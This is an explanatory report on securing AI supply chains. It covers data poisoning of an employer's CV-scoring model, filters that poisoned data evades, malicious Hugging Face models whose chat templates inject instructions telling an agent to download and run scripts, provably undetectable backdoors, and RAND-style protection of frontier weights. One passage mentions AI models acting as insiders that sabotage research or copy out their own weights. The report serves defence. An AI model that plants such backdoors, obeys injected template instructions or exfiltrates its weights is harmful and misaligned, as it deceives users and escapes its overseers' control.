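In their draft standard, CEN and CENELEC apply their sequence of prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control to data poisoning. Their definition includes poisoning of data that a system looks up while running, so for the employer it covers the job descriptions and hiring policy as well as the training set.

The first step in prevention is to separate training from other systems. ETSI's provision 5.2.2-3 requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. Non-public training data may exist only in those environments. An intruder who took over the server behind the employer's web form could then not reach the training job or the prepared training set.

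The provision is awkward for this employer if read literally, because recruiters need the same applications in their everyday database. A workable interpretation is that the provision covers the prepared dataset, which joins applications to outcomes, and allows one controlled transfer of new data each month. That transfer is also the natural time to check the new data.

Separate identities limit the damage if an attacker takes over one part of the system. NIST suggests them for training pipelines, the services that run the model, and the agents that monitor it. The employer's training job could then read approved data and write a new model but not release it, and the scoring service could not alter the data used to train the next model. If the training job, scoring service and monitoring agent shared an account, the log would record that the account had changed a file but not which program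 had done it.

A misleading CV gets past all of this because it arrives by the approved route, but the employer can limit how much any one source contributes. ETSI suggests that developers who offer outside customers access to a model limit the rate of access, partly so that an attacker cannot poison the model quickly. The employer could similarly cap how many applications from one agency enter the training set. A fixed number would be safer than a percentage because the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share.

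Waiting before assigning labels can help, as it would with Wikipedia. If the employer records a hire as a success only after the probation period, there is more time to discover a false claim. However, the model then learns from older outcomes.

### Detecting poison before release

ETSI's provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers, data custodians and operators to apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs, but does not specify which checks. The simplest checks search for things that should not be in a CV, such as hidden text or system commands. Outlier checks flag records that are unusual compared with the rest. Another check compares word frequencies with those in a trusted reference set, which can expose a trigger that normal writers never use. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that word-frequency checks and review by a language model stop standard poisoning attacks.

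These checks do worse when the poisoned data resembles ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attack that recovers users' conversations from models fine-tuned on them. The poisoned records taught the model to respond to a topic, such as matrices in linear algebra, with a question about it, and this behavior carried over to questions that other users had contributed. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model.

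The best filter tested reached an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned records that a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter that found 38 of 100 poisoned records and raised 62 false alarms, for example, would score about 0.38.

In the recruitment case, an applicant could not exploit such a leak alone, because applicants never see the model's output, but a recruiter who can query the model might be able to if the system returns text as well as scores. NIST's outline covers this under exfiltration and suggests testing whether an attacker can introduce data that makes other training data easier to extract.

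Draganov and colleagues tested an attack that is even harder to filter out. They instructed one model to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to write short answers to unrelated questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models also came to favour the target, despite 11 defences, including a language model given an exact description of the attack and another that rewrote every answer. In most of these experiments, the attacker had supplied the entire data set. That could happen to an employer that bought a ready-made collection of machine-written CVs, but not to one that receives CVs from thousands of separate applicants.

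Quality filters are a poor substitute for poison filters. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a method for filtering image and text data before training, treats quality and malicious influence as different targets. Graf and colleagues measured how well an openly published quality pipeline would stop an attacker who posts comments under web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When they replaced these with planted text in a simulation, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages then passed every filter. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training set. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters offered almost no specific protection against poison. An attacker would need to post on somewhat under 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible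 with automated tools.

When poisoned examples are rare, even a good filter can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose the employer's filter catches 90 of 100 planted applications and wrongly flags 5% of the 39,900 honest ones. It flags 2,085 applications, and only about one in 23 is poisoned. The employer can have someone read them all, which is the work the system was bought to avoid, or delete them all and lose nearly 2,000 honest examples. In both cases, the ten planted applications that the filter missed stay in the training data.

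The last check before release is a quality threshold. The metrics in NIST's outline may include the reliability of a model's training data and its resilience to known types of attack. A threshold based on accuracy would stop poisoning that makes the model worse for everybody, but it would probably miss a backdoor. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and never issued the malicious command in the samples from the ordinary command-line test. The employer would learn more by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of the data and seeing whether its checks find it. CEN and CENELEC's draft has clauses on poisoning resistance testing and acceptance criteria, so providers may have to set such thresholds.

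Other defences work during or after training. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), both kinds need access to the model's internals, and those applied after training also need a small set of clean data. The employer has that access if it holds the weights itself, but perhaps not if it fine-tunes through a supplier's online service. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which presents a defence for models that summarise text, includes a version that relies on the model's behaviour, for people who have only the finished model and know nothing about its training data.

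### Repeating the checks at each retraining

A data set that is clean at first may not stay clean, so Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires the checks to be repeated whenever developers revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which for this employer means every month.

Some of the checks need more data than one monthly batch contains. An attacker who spreads 100 planted applications over a year sends about eight a month, among some 8,700 CVs. Eight similar applications may look like coincidence where 100 would not, so the employer should run its comparisons on the accumulated data as well as on the latest batch.

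Feedback carries a further risk because the model's scores affect its future training data. The employer learns how candidates perform only if they get an interview, and the scores determine who gets one. If a planted phrase raises scores, more candidates who use it will be interviewed. Some will do well, and their applications will enter the next training set as successes containing the phrase, without further action by the attacker. The employer could counter this by interviewing a few candidates chosen at random, whatever their scores, and comparing their results with those of candidates selected by score.

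Training on clean feedback sometimes removes a backdoor, but the evidence is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, further training on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor from the previous stage. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, but the attack's success rate barely changed, falling from 92.0% of prompts to 91.3%. The two backdoors entered at different stages, which may explain the difference. An employer that finds poison in its data should not assume that later retraining will remove the backdoor.

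To look for false outcomes entered by staff, the employer can record who entered each one and check whether the recruits one manager marked as successes later performed as well as other managers' recruits. This can reveal honest mistakes as well as fraud, but a small team may produce too few outcomes for a meaningful comparison.

### A hundred planted applications

Suppose a recruitment agency knows that the employer will train a model on past applications. It adds the same phrase to the CVs of 100 strong candidates, most of whom do well at interview. These make up 0.25% of the 40,000 applications in the training set. The model learns to associate the phrase with success, and the agency then adds it to the CVs of weak candidates.

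The data in this scheme is poisoned even though every record is true. The candidates exist, they wrote or approved their CVs, and the recruiters recorded the outcomes correctly. The data therefore has integrity, both in the sense that nobody modified it without authorisation and in ISO's sense that it is accurate.

It is uncertain whether 100 applications would be enough. Ninety examples in a fine-tuning set of 24,500 were enough to plant a trigger, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples taught a fine-tuned model to treat chosen phrases as negative. Neither experiment involved scoring CVs, but the employer would be unwise to dismiss the attack just because 0.25% is a small share.

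Whether the employer's controls notice the applications depends largely on the phrase.

| Control | A phrase that nobody else uses | An ordinary business phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights, change control and hashes | No | No |
| Search for hidden text, commands and duplicates | No | No |
| Comparison of word frequencies | Probably | Probably not |
| Comparison of results by agency | Perhaps, once weak candidates start to score well | Perhaps, once weak candidates start to score well |
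| Accuracy threshold on ordinary CVs | No | No |

Triggers that are ordinary phrases are harder to handle, and they are realistic. Hu and colleagues used file paths that could occur naturally in the target's own work, and paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents also worked as triggers.

The employer may therefore learn of the scheme only from an outsider, such as a former employee of the agency. ETSI says in provision 5.2.4-2 that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". Developers must document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI also recommends recording at least the data's source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, so that developers can tell whether a reported attack affected them.

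The requirement covers only publicly sourced data, and job applications are not public. For fine-tuning data and human feedback, ETSI recommends documenting the sources, although it requires an audit trail for data sets in general. The employer would benefit from recording the agency, the account and the time for every application, and the person and the time for every outcome.

With those records, the employer can respond within hours by pausing retraining and searching for everything the agency sent. The date of the first planted application shows which versions of the model could have learned from it. If the employer also keeps records of individual decisions, they show which applicants those versions scored.

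The employer can remove every application the agency sent without knowing which CVs contain the phrase. If the agency sent 600, the employer loses 1.5% of its data. It does not need a filter to separate poisoned records from clean ones, which the filters in the 2026 experiments did badly. The employer then starts again from the model it bought and fine-tunes it on the remaining data. Continuing from last month's weights would be riskier, because they already contain what the model learned from the planted applications. Without source records, the employer would have to search 40,000 applications for a phrase it may not recognise, or discard them all.

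Until the new model is ready, the employer could contain the consequences, which the draft standard calls control. It could have a person review high scores for the agency's candidates, or return to a model from before the first planted application if it kept one. It could also keep the agency's later applications out of training.

Source records also have limits. If the agency had sent the 100 applications through the web form under the candidates' own names, the records would show 100 unrelated sources. Connection addresses and submission times might link some of them, but a careful attacker can vary both, and the employer would need a reason to keep such personal details. An insider could also alter the records to hide where an application came from. Hashing guards against this if the employer computes the hash as soon as the application arrives and stores it where the people who handle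 applications cannot change it.

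## Checking models and components obtained from others

The employer can trace the applications in its own training set, but the outside developer finished the language model before the employer saw it. Organisations have the same problem with ordinary software, most of which contains code written by strangers, and they have four established ways to deal with it. They review suppliers before buying. They keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product and their versions. They check digital signatures to confirm who issued a file. They scan components against public lists of known flaws to find what needs patching.

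All four practices can also be applied to models, data sets and adapters (small files of extra weights that change a larger model's behaviour), but each leaves something out.

| Practice | What carries over | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier review | Questions about staff, servers and past incidents | How the supplier chose and checked its training data |
| Bill of materials | The software libraries that the model needs | Parent models and data sets, unless the format has fields for them |
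| Signature | Who issued the files, and whether they have changed | Behaviour that the issuer trained into the weights |
| Vulnerability scanning | Flaws in the software that loads the model | Most backdoors, since they appear on no list of known flaws |

ETSI requires organisations to apply conventional secure software supply chain processes to AI. Anyone who uses an external component must also carry out due diligence on it that covers AI-specific risks. Under provision 5.2.3-2, an operator that chooses a poorly documented or secured model must justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that there was no other supplier. The operator must also assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with users.

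Many public models would probably need such a justification. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the usual document describing a model. Fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. Appel also found that existing standards for such documents leave out security.

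NIST lists SR-04 (provenance) and SR-11 (component authenticity) as candidate controls for its predictive AI overlay, but the overlay's outline has no AI guidance for either. In NIST's general catalogue, SR-04 requires an organisation to document where its systems, components and data came from, and SR-11 requires procedures for detecting and reporting counterfeits. Only SR-11 is in the moderate baseline, so that baseline does not require an organisation to document provenance.

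### Files that can run code

Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them. Pickle, a Python format that many PyTorch models use, rebuilds saved objects by following instructions in the file. An attacker can add a command to those instructions, and the computer will run it as soon as someone loads the model.

The employer can reduce this risk in three steps:

1. It chooses a format that stores only weights and their labels. The best known is safetensors, which NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes as guaranteeing no remote code execution.
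2. It scans anything that arrives in another format. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, already checks uploads for malware, unsafe pickle files and exposed secrets such as passwords, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that it also uses two outside scanning services.
3. It first loads the model on an isolated machine without internet access, and refuses any custom code that comes with it.

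Many developers skip these steps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 6.6% of Hugging Face models released with weights used safetensors. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. Not every flagged model contains an attack, and code can refer to a model that nobody has run. But when Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in the code that used these models, they found no checks of a model's origin and no attempts to clean the files.

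Refusing custom code works only if the loading software enforces the refusal correctly. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month, has a setting meant to block unreviewed code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, researchers at Zafran Security found that the library checked a repository and then loaded its code roughly 0.3 seconds later, so an attacker who changed the repository in between could get code past the check. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026, and conventional patching is enough to protect users against it.

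### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models from two uploaders. By the next day the models had been downloaded 2,428 times, though fewer people may have been affected because one person can download a file several times. Düzgün searched for malicious files in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer, so the count does not measure how common unsafe pickle files or backdoors in weights are.

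One uploader, Mir2k, hid a Windows program in GGUF files after the end of the weights, where the software that loads the model ignores it. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Mir2k later rewrote the files' chat templates, the small programs that turn each conversation into the text the model reads, so that the model would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program.

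The other uploader, timdedid, used only the template. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false instruction telling an agent to download and run a script.

Safetensors prevents the hidden program, because its loader rejects files with unexplained extra bytes. But models in this format still come with a template, usually in a separate file, and that template can be malicious. In the recruitment case, an altered template could include an instruction to favour one agency's candidates. The weights would be genuine, and a malware scanner would probably not flag a sentence about recruitment. The employer can catch this by reading the template, which is short, and should read it again whenever it downloads a new version.

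Removing a model from one site does not remove it from others. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that all five repositories were offline by 29 November, but that Ollama, another distribution service, still offered one of the files. KIberblick identified the file by its hash, without downloading the model.

### How model signing works

A model's popularity is poor evidence that it is genuine. In May 2026 a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer (2026) found that the repository contained a script that downloaded password-stealing malware (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*). The repository showed more than 200,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer said the figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" (quoted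 in Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*).

ETSI's provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release. A hash lets users detect damaged or altered downloads, but an attacker who can replace a model file can often also replace a hash published on the same page. A signature is stronger because it ties the hashes to the signer's identity.

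The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a common format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a software library that implements it, explains the process:

1. The developer's program computes a hash for every file in the release, including weights and configuration files, and puts the hashes in a list.
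2. The developer signs the whole list, either with its own private key or by logging in with an account from Google, GitHub or Microsoft. If it logs in, the Sigstore service issues a short-lived certificate for that account.
3. The program saves the signature as a separate file. With Sigstore, it also enters the event in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, so developers can look there for signatures they did not make.
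4. The user states whose signature to expect. The program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list.

A signature check is useful only if the user knows whose signature to expect, because a criminal can validly sign a malicious model with their own account. The employer should therefore get the developer's signing identity from the purchase contract, not from the download page. It can also sign its own model after each monthly retraining and set the scoring service to reject unsigned weights.

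Model repositories have been the first to adopt signing. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

### Compressed copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, rather than the weights its developer released. A third party often makes this copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest third party could sign a backdoored copy just as validly.

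A buyer could check a compressed copy of a model by repeating the compression and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. Most of the missing information was about the software environment, which matters because small differences in how computers round numbers change the finished file. However, for four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

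An approximate match offers less protection than an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and that a targeted change could also escape their statistical test. The employer can avoid this problem by obtaining the signed original and doing the compression itself, but compression may preserve any backdoor already in the original.

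### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials adds parent models and data sets to the usual list of software. Two common formats support this. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI models and data sets in version 3.0 (2024). CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added support for machine learning models in version 1.5 (2023).

The supplier lists each component with its version, its origin and, where possible, its hash. The buyer compares the hashes with the files it received and keeps the list. When someone later reports a malicious data set or parent model, the buyer can search the list instead of asking every supplier.

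A model can inherit problems from its parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. Nguyen and colleagues describe a flagged text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Other developers had fine-tuned 24 models from it, some of which inherited its unsafe file format. A company using one of these models would need to know the parent's name to realise that the warning might apply to its own model. Nguyen and colleagues used labels that identify a model's parent to find a total of 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones.

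A bill of materials is still a statement by the supplier. If the supplier leaves out a data set, the buyer cannot reliably detect the omission by examining the model's weights. Even an accurate entry for a huge collection of web pages will not reveal a few hundred poisoned ones.

### Backdoors that tests may miss

A valid signature shows where a model came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If the developer planted a backdoor, or trained the model on poisoned data without noticing, the signature will still be valid. The organization using the model would have to find the backdoor in the model itself, and there are mathematical limits on how well anyone can do that.

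*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which a client hires a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "interview" and "reject". The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

In the first case, the client can only submit inputs and see the answers. The company builds a hidden check into the model that looks for a valid digital signature in small details of the input and changes the answer when it finds one. Without the key, the client would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so no feasible amount of testing would reveal it. This construction works for any classifier, and the proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does.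 However, someone who could inspect the model's structure might notice the extra check.

Goldwasser and colleagues then consider a client who has full access to the weights and training data. Their proof for this case covers only certain simple models, in which training adjusts the connections from a layer of randomly chosen weights. The company draws those random weights from a subtly skewed distribution, and distinguishing them from properly drawn weights would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof does not extend to the large language model that the employer bought.

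Good test results do not rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled and dishonest developer. Backdoors from poisoned web text may be easier to find, because the attacker controls only some of the training data and not the training process.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for backdoors of this kind. Poisoned language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and searches it for possible triggers. It then tests each possible trigger for characteristic changes in the model's output and internal activity. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models without advance information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But it needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed output. It might find a secret phrase that always produces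 the top score, but would be less likely to find a backdoor that slightly favours one agency's candidates.

### What the employer can verify

ETSI's provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the employer cannot rely only on the developer's published scores. ETSI does not specify which evaluations to run. If the employer receives the model's files, it can check many things itself, but each check still requires it to trust something it has not verified.

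| Question | What the employer can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did the files come from the developer? | The signature, against the identity in the contract | That nobody misused the developer's key or account |
| Has anyone changed them since? | The hashes of all signed files | That the developer signed the right version |
| Can loading the model run code? | The file format, scan results and an isolated first load | That the loading software has no unknown flaws |
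| Does the template add instructions? | The text of the template | Very little |
| What went into the model? | The bill of materials and model card | That both are complete and true |
| Does it score CVs well? | Results on the employer's own test CVs | Its behaviour on CVs unlike those |
| Does it contain a backdoor? | Scans for triggers and unusual behaviour | That the scans have not missed one |

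If the employer uses the model through the developer's online service, it receives no files and cannot make most of these checks. It can still read the documentation and run its own evaluations, but the developer could replace the model after the employer has tested it. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned access, which would let the employer test a new version before switching.

Supplier review is the main control for the matters in the last column. The employer can ask who could change the weights, how the developer screened its training data and whether it will report any poisoning it discovers later. The employer can also write the answers into the contract, so that a false answer would give it a legal claim, though probably only after the model had unfairly rejected some applicants.

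## Protecting model weights under company risk frameworks

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, worry that somebody will steal the finished weights. They have written policies that link the security a model needs to what it can do. These company risk frameworks go beyond conventional controls because weights are an unusual thing to protect.

### Why weights are an unusual asset

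A model's weights fit in a few files that hold most of what the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A rival would need data, computers and expertise to build an equal model, while a thief would need computers to run the stolen one and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

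Encryption is the usual way to protect valuable files, and it protects model weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. To run the model, however, the computer normally has to decrypt the weights in memory, and a model that serves customers runs all day. An intruder who controls the machine can copy the decrypted weights from memory.

A theft of weights cannot be undone. A company can reset stolen passwords and a bank can cancel stolen cards, but a developer cannot switch off a copy of its model on someone else's computer. The thief can run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing cases at Meta and Mistral.

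The size of model weights is the one advantage their defenders have. Frontier models take up terabytes, so copying one takes time and produces traffic that staff can notice. The know-how behind a model lacks this protection because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, a brief conversation can convey some of it. A developer could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose the methods that produced them.

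### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the strongest attacker each should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
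| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access control, multifactor authentication, an access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by two people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
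| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

NIST's baselines get stricter as the potential damage from a failure increases, whereas RAND's security levels (SLs) are based on the strength of the attacker. RAND's lower levels consist mostly of conventional controls, which the higher levels retain. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for government contractors, and SL4 includes the US government's strictest standard for ordinary cloud services. Most of the measures designed around model weights begin at SL3.

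The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore closer to informed guesses. RAND presents all five lists as aids to calibration, not as a compliance standard.

The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to get into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. The case shows how outsiders can gain access through a supplier, although using a model is not the same as stealing its weights.

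### Few copies and approval by two people

Anyone with permission to open a file can usually copy it too. At SL3, RAND would have even authorised staff work with the weights only through restricted interfaces that prevent copying. One accepts text and returns text. Another lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data comes out. A third is a computer with no network connection, in a room that nobody may enter or leave with an electronic device.

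These interfaces are easy to get wrong. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time would let a researcher obtain them all by calling it repeatedly. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) gives full access to the weights, so SL3 would disrupt existing work.

RAND would limit access to the isolated room to 50 people and the ability to copy the weights to 20. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a wait of about 24 hours. Without the wait, an attacker who had taken over two employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight. One of the main disputes among the experts was how far to cut access. Some wanted to give access to no more than a few dozen people, while others thought this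 unnecessary or unworkable.

Limits on copies also affect what a developer can sell. If the employer runs the CV model on its own servers, a thief can target either the employer's copy of the weights or the developer's, whichever is less protected. A developer that needs SL3 for a model would have to demand SL3 from every such customer or offer the model only as an online service.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

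A developer can slow the theft of model weights by capping the speed of every connection that leaves the place where they are stored. Copying 1 terabyte of weights over a link capped at 1 megabyte a second would take about 11.6 days. Staff have that long to notice the theft and cut the connection.

A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume that the thief will compress the weights to 4 bits each, since such copies still perform decently. The table assumes that the original stores each weight in 16 bits. For models built from many specialised parts, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND's example limit for SL4 allows no more than 5% of the size of the weights to leave in a year, counted over all connections. For a terabyte, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is much stricter than a limit of a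 megabyte a second.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1,000 GB | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the compressed copy | 62.5 GB | 17 hours | 15 months |

At SL4, the cap on outgoing data has to be enforced in hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit. The cap also has to cover the total amount of data transferred. RAND suggests that a researcher might receive a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to take a terabyte. Fifty colluding researchers would need 20 months, or five months if the weights were compressed.

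A cap on outbound data is hardest to apply to a popular public service. If a service sends its users a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, any cap that allows those answers through also allows a terabyte out in under three days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some considered it very useful and cheap, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first view for research copies, where little data has to leave, and the second for busy public services. A cap can't prevent model extraction, which requires only the model's answers.

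### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running. The processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. An intruder who has taken over the operating system, or a dishonest administrator, sees only encrypted data. RAND describes how this should work for weights:

1. The sealed area generates an encryption key and never releases it.
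2. The developer stores the weights encrypted under that key.
3. The sealed area runs only code that the developer has audited and signed.
4. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the model's response.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this control was valuable, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for production use and did not protect against physical attack. In *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 survey by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, leaders in the field ranked it the fourth most important priority.

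According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and chip vendors do not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. Current designs also do not stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. One research design addresses this by certifying the whole sequence of tasks. Alternatively, a developer could run only programs that it has verified not to leak, alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chip vendor but makes the software more complicated.

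*After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that US agencies prioritise research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware. It also proposes a small pilot to find out what running a model under advanced security would cost.

### Insiders

Least privilege cannot keep out employees whose jobs require access to the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all staff and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems. Outside testers should receive employee credentials so that they can attempt what a dishonest employee would. Reporting by colleagues also matters. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases that ended in conviction, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

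Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting and monitoring, with two people present whenever anyone works in the most sensitive areas. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough or would need the government's help. They also count AI models as possible insiders, since a model that helps with research might sabotage that research or try to copy its own weights out. Most defences against spies would also help against this threat, but their draft has no measures specific to it.

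### The draft standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) comes from a non-profit task force. The task force wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Its assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

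The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, as is NIST's own AI project, but the two can apply the same control very differently. NIST's outline applies the exfiltration control to a model's answers, while Thiergart and colleagues use it to require a physical limit on the data that can leave.

In this design, the whole development network has no outside connection. Within it, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only approved and signed code. A slow link carries results out of the enclave, and anything larger must travel on encrypted physical media. To save bandwidth, the developer can remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers.

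The design mainly suits a company that uses its best model for its own research and does not need to offer it to the public. Even then, it could make training across several sites impractical. The draft mentions carrying each day's updates between sites on physical media as a speculative solution.

### What triggers stronger security at three companies

At least 12 companies have published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares them. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all begin with capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs more protection.

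| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 2026 | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Capabilities that trigger security | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in several domains |
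| Security required | Anthropic's existing "ASL-3" protections; SL4 only as advice to the whole industry | Security controls at High; safeguards during development as well at Critical | A recommended security level for each capability level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Mainly the company itself |
| Who oversees or reviews | Board, a separate trust and, in some cases, outside reviewers | A committee of the board | Few outside checks |

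Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt at each threshold from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or better for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends SL4 to the industry for models that could automate AI research, and its own plan for these models includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development.

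In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met that last threshold, for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. So by its own account, the industry now needs security at about SL4. Anthropic has not promised to reach that level by any date.

In May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's influence from the attackers ASL-3 covers. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way around the model's refusals) than from a theft. This argument is reasonable for novices who want a weapon but weaker for automated research, where one theft by one state would matter. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends restraints on every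 insider, including the chief executive.

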